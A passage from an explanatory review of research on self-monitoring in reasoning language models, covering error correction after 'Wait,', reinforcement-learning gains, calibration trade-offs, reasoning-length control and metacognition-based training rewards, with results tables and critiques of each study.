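| Mixed reasoning | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| Finding a program's input | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Finding a program's output | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.38 | 0.49 |
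| Grade-school mathematics | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.26 | 0.75 |
| Grade-school mathematics, cleaned | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.32 | 0.75 |
| Trivia | 0.72 | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.73 |

As pretraining went on, models mentioned mistakes more often, whether the mistakes were planted or their own, but they corrected their own much less reliably. The researchers think models learn to recognise their errors before they learn to repair them. However, the two versions of the test also differ in difficulty, because the one on a model's own errors kept only questions that every checkpoint of a given model size had got wrong. This left as few as 41 questions in one set.

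The word "Wait," may have done part of the monitoring for the model. To measure its effect, the researchers compared it with no added text and with the sentence "Wait, I made a mistake". Accuracy after "Wait," closely followed

$$e\,A_{\text{told}} + (1-e)\,A_{\text{silent}},$$

where $e$ is how often the model mentioned an error after "Wait,", $A_{\text{told}}$ is its accuracy after the full sentence, and $A_{\text{silent}}$ is the rate at which it gave the right answer with no added text and no mention of an error. For example, if these were 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1, accuracy after "Wait," would be 34 per cent. Once a model mentioned an error, then, it did about as well as if someone had told it there was one.

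This is good evidence that recognising an error helps a model recover from it. It is weaker evidence that the model can tell when there is an error, because every problem in the test had faulty reasoning. A model that wrote "I made a mistake" after every "Wait," would get a perfect score for mentioning mistakes. The experiment measures $h$ but not $f$. Measuring only $h$ would have been misleading for concept injection, where base models claimed to detect injections about as often when there were none. Running the test on correct reasoning too would show whether models learn to tell faulty reasoning from correct reasoning during pretraining, or only become more likely to object.

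In the study, every right answer counts as reflection, even if the model never mentions a mistake. But a model could also get the right answer by ignoring the faulty reasoning and solving the problem from the beginning. Some of the improvement during pretraining could therefore come from the model getting better at mathematics.

### Why some models gain more from reinforcement learning

If models learn to check their work during pretraining, reinforcement learning should work better on those that already do it. Gandhi and colleagues tested this in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025) with Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. They looked for four behaviours: verifying a result, backtracking from a failed approach, setting subgoals, and working backwards from the target.

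Qwen-2.5-3B showed these behaviours before reinforcement learning and improved a lot during it. Llama-3.2-3B, a model of similar size, lacked them and improved much less. After training on data curated for these behaviours, Llama improved about as much as Qwen with the same reinforcement learning.

As with confidence ratings, reinforcement learning can only strengthen checks that the model sometimes produces. Suppose training samples eight attempts at each problem. If the model backtracks in 1 per cent of its attempts, about 8 per cent of problems will have at least one attempt that backtracks. If it backtracks in 20 per cent, about 83 per cent will. In those problems, training can reinforce backtracking when it leads to a right answer.

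Gandhi and colleagues conclude that the behaviours cause the improvement, and the experiment on Llama supports this better than a comparison of two existing models would, but the evidence comes from only one game and two small models. Backtracking and verification mattered most in Countdown, where a player can check any attempt by doing the arithmetic. Answers to history questions and legal reasoning can't be checked as easily, so the same habits may help less there.

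The two studies suggest that models learn to correct themselves during pretraining, and that a reward based only on correctness makes self-correction more frequent and more useful. DeepSeek's account of R1 is therefore incomplete, but reinforcement learning may still explain why current models check their work so often without being asked.

### Better reasoning without better self-assessment

Better self-monitoring should help models distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones. Sha, Sun and colleagues tested whether longer reasoning has this effect in five experiments on 17 models (*A trade-off between reasoning ability and metacognitive sensitivity in large language models*, 2026). According to the survey by Liu and colleagues, long reasoning improved the models' answers but made their self-assessments less accurate. Training smaller models on the reasoning of larger ones also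 made them worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, and in some model families the smallest model did this best.

The experiments covered only digit-manipulation tasks, so the trade-off may not hold for other kinds of reasoning. Sha and colleagues suggest that a long series of steps is harder to evaluate. Another possible cause is that reasoning removes the easy errors. If a model solves every simple problem and fails only where a subtle step goes wrong, its remaining errors look more like its correct answers. Discrimination could then fall even if the model inspected any given solution just as well as before.

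Other findings in the survey suggest that reflective text is a poor guide to self-monitoring. Barkan and colleagues found that leading models could predict their success on a task better than chance, but that reasoning models were no better at this than others. Reflection often barely changed a model's confidence, although finding a real mistake should lower it. Xiang and colleagues used signs of reflection to decide when a model had reasoned enough, which shortened its reasoning by almost 35 per cent with little loss of accuracy. Much of the removed text, including any checks in it, was evidently not needed to reach the right answer.

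The trade-off seems avoidable. Yeom and colleagues added the model's own signals about whether its answers were correct to the training objective, which improved both accuracy and calibration. Their result fits the experiments that rewarded stated confidence.

### Keeping track of length

A simpler test of monitoring is whether a model can track how long it has been reasoning. Marjanović, Patel and colleagues examined this in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) by telling R1 in the prompt how many reasoning tokens it could use. Liu and colleagues cite the study as evidence that R1 can't detect the length of its own reasoning.

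That conclusion is too strong, because staying within a length limit requires control as well as monitoring, and a reward for right answers alone doesn't train a model to stop. To test monitoring alone, an experimenter would stop the model partway through and ask how much it had written.

The length of R1's reasoning was uneven in other ways too. It reasoned for longer about sentences that people find hard to parse, but it also produced long, repetitive loops over the simple sentences that Marjanović and colleagues included as controls.

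The survey describes research on two smaller models distilled from R1, based on Qwen and Llama, that found reliable internal estimates of how far through their reasoning the models were. Such an estimate requires some prediction of where the reasoning will end, as well as a count of tokens so far. However, a probe might partly infer the position from the text alone, because a restatement of the question usually comes early and phrases such as "so the final answer" come late.

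*ThinkEdit* (2025) provides evidence that reasoning length also depends on the model's internal state. In distilled versions of R1, the researchers found a direction in the activations linked to reasoning length and traced very short reasoning to a small set of attention heads. Editing those heads' weights raised accuracy by 5.4 per cent on responses with short reasoning and by 2.4 per cent overall. The direction might set the length without tracking it, so this is evidence about control more than monitoring.

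Liu and colleagues suggest that R1 and its distilled versions may differ fundamentally in their self-monitoring. But the difference in measurement is enough to explain the differing results, since one comes from R1's behaviour and the other from the activations of different models. Fitting the same probe to R1 would settle whether their self-monitoring differs.

### Writing the monitoring into training examples

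The most direct way to teach a model to check its reasoning is to train it on text that contains such checking. *Mirroring the Mind* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2026) calls its version of this Metacognitive Behavioral Tuning. It starts from errors in which a model finds the right answer and then discards it. These errors made up at least a third of Qwen3-8B's wrong responses on each of three question sets.

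In one example, Qwen3-4B had to name the child of Caroline LeRoy's spouse. It correctly found that her husband was Daniel Webster and that he had a son, Fletcher. It then wrote "Wait", a word that supposedly marks self-correction, and wrongly rejected Fletcher because his mother was Webster's first wife. The question didn't require the child to be Caroline's.

The training has three steps:

1. A larger model, gpt-oss-120b, acts as a teacher. It receives the question, the documents and the right answer.
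2. The teacher writes reasoning in five phases: understanding the question, planning, working while checking each step, correcting errors, and verifying the conclusion. In one version it writes from scratch, and in the other it rewrites the smaller model's own reasoning. If that reasoning was wrong, the teacher adds a passage that finds the flaw and changes course.
3. The smaller model goes through supervised fine-tuning on this text, then reinforcement learning that rewards overlap between its final answer and the right one.

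Since the teacher has the right answer, it can express doubt only at steps that are actually flawed. The smaller model has to imitate those doubts without having the answer. It might learn to recognize flawed steps, or only that good reasoning includes an expression of doubt.

The researchers trained on one question set, HotpotQA, and also tested on others. These results are for Qwen3-4B on MuSiQue, a harder set, with another model judging the answers. A runaway response is one longer than 32,768 tokens.

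| Training | Accuracy | Average length in tokens | Runaway responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.7% | 1,403 | 2 |
| Reward for the answer only | 61.3% | 2,447 | 73 |
| Monitoring text written from scratch, then reward | 63.4% | 485 | 0 |
| Monitoring text rewritten from the model's own, then reward | 63.6% | 739 | 1 |
| Teacher's ordinary reasoning, then reward | 66.6% | 5,450 | 285 |

Training on the monitoring text improved accuracy by about two points compared with rewarding only the answer. On a third question set, 2WikiMultiHopQA, it didn't improve accuracy. The gains were much larger for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, whose accuracy on MuSiQue rose from 34.9 to 45.3 per cent. But a small model also has the most to learn from a teacher's worked solutions, whether or not they include monitoring text.

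Training on the teacher's ordinary reasoning, with no special monitoring phases, gave the best accuracy (last row of the table). The five-phase structure therefore doesn't explain the improvement in answers. Its benefit is that the model reasons briefly and stops.

Stopping at the right time could be a sign of better monitoring, since the model has to recognise that it has enough evidence. Kim and colleagues measured this with an overthinking score, the average share of a correct response that comes after progress stops. A 1,000-token response that completes its solution after 600 tokens scores 0.4. An underthinking score applies the same calculation to wrong responses that get stuck before reaching a solution. Their training lowered both scores.

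The model may simply have learned to write short responses because its training examples were short. The researchers compared two other methods of shortening reasoning, and both caused hundreds of runaway responses, so brevity alone isn't easy to teach. But neither method used a teacher that knew the answer. A fairer comparison would train a model on equally short solutions from the same teacher, without the checking and correction.

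A model also rated the reasoning for metacognition on a scale from 0 to 5, and the rewriting method scored highest. The rating measures how actively a response displays planning, doubt and verification, whether or not the answer is right. A response that doubted several correct steps and missed the only error could score well, so the rating doesn't measure how accurate the monitoring is.

### Rewarding knowledge and plans

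Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognition as Reward*, put the reward on the process instead. Their models write each response in a fixed format. They list the facts and rules the problem requires, set out a plan, carry it out and give an answer. If a model finds that something is missing, it can add a "lookback" that states what it needs and then supplies it. The reward has three parts, each between 0 and 1:

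$$R = \frac{k+r}{n} + a(1-0.3s) + c.$$

Here $n$ is the number of facts the problem requires, $k is how many the model lists at the start, and $r$ is how many it adds by looking back. A grading model estimates $a$, how closely the reasoning follows the plan, and sets $s$ to 1 if the model reached its answer by a shortcut that bypassed the plan and to 0 otherwise. A right answer gives $c = 1$.

The process can count for as much as the answer:

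| Response | Facts | Plan | Answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names 4 of 5 facts, follows its plan closely ($a = 0.9$), wrong answer | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0 | 1.70 |
| Names 2 of 5 facts, follows its plan loosely ($a = 0.5$) with a shortcut, right answer | 0.40 | 0.35 | 1 | 1.75 |

A correctness-only reward would give these responses 0 and 1.

Little of this reward depends on self-monitoring, although the method is named after metacognition. Listing the facts that a chemistry problem requires mostly takes knowledge of chemistry. A fact earns the same reward whether the model lists it at once or adds it later after noticing it was missing. The formula also doesn't penalise irrelevant facts, so a long list is safer than a selective one. The reward for following the plan might discourage correction, since a model that abandons a bad plan halfway through is no longer doing what it said it would.

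Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters on about 32,000 questions in science and medicine. GPT-5.1 wrote the list of required facts for each question, and a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters did the grading. For comparison, they trained the same models with a correctness-only reward. These are some of the results for the 9-billion-parameter model:

| Test | Before training | Correctness only | Full reward |
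|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | 67.0 | 71.1 | 74.7 |
| FrontierScience (expert science) | 42.4 | 39.0 | 50.0 |
| ResearchQA (research questions) | 74.6 | 73.4 | 76.0 |
| LLMEval-Med (medicine) | 66.7 | 66.3 | 68.7 |
| Average of all ten science and medical tests | 64.6 | 65.0 | 67.6 |

The full reward beat the correctness-only reward on all ten tests. Its average advantage was 2.6 points, or 1.7 points without FrontierScience, where it was 11 points. For the smaller model, the advantage was only one point on FrontierScience and 1.2 points on average.

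The evidence that the process itself improved is weaker. On three sets of questions about long documents, scores for naming the required facts rose by an average of 17.2 points and scores for following the plan by 10.7. But Chen and colleagues compared these scores only with those of the untrained model, not with those of the copy trained for correctness. The grader was the same model that had supplied the rewards, and the prompt required the same format as in training. The scores therefore show that the model got better at what the reward measured, and that the improvement carried over to a new kind of question.

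Removing one part of the reward at a time helps to identify where the gain came from. The correctness-only averages here come from the individual test scores:

| Reward | Science | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 64.1 | 66.4 |
| Full reward | 67.6 | 67.7 |
| Without the reward for the right answer | 66.5 | 66.8 |
| Without the reward for naming facts | 66.0 | 66.2 |
| Without the reward for following the plan | 65.6 | 66.7 |

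A model that got no reward for right answers still did better than one rewarded only for right answers. Better monitoring is one possible reason, but the lists of facts also carry information from GPT-5.1, a much stronger model. The smaller model learns from each reward which facts matter for a problem, and a right-or-wrong mark contains far less information.

The medicine results fit this explanation, because the advantage over correctness-only training disappeared when the researchers removed the reward for naming facts. In science, 1.9 points of the advantage remained without that reward. Knowledge from GPT-5.1 can't explain those 1.9 points, but guidance from the large grading model could, and so could the habit of making a plan and keeping to it.
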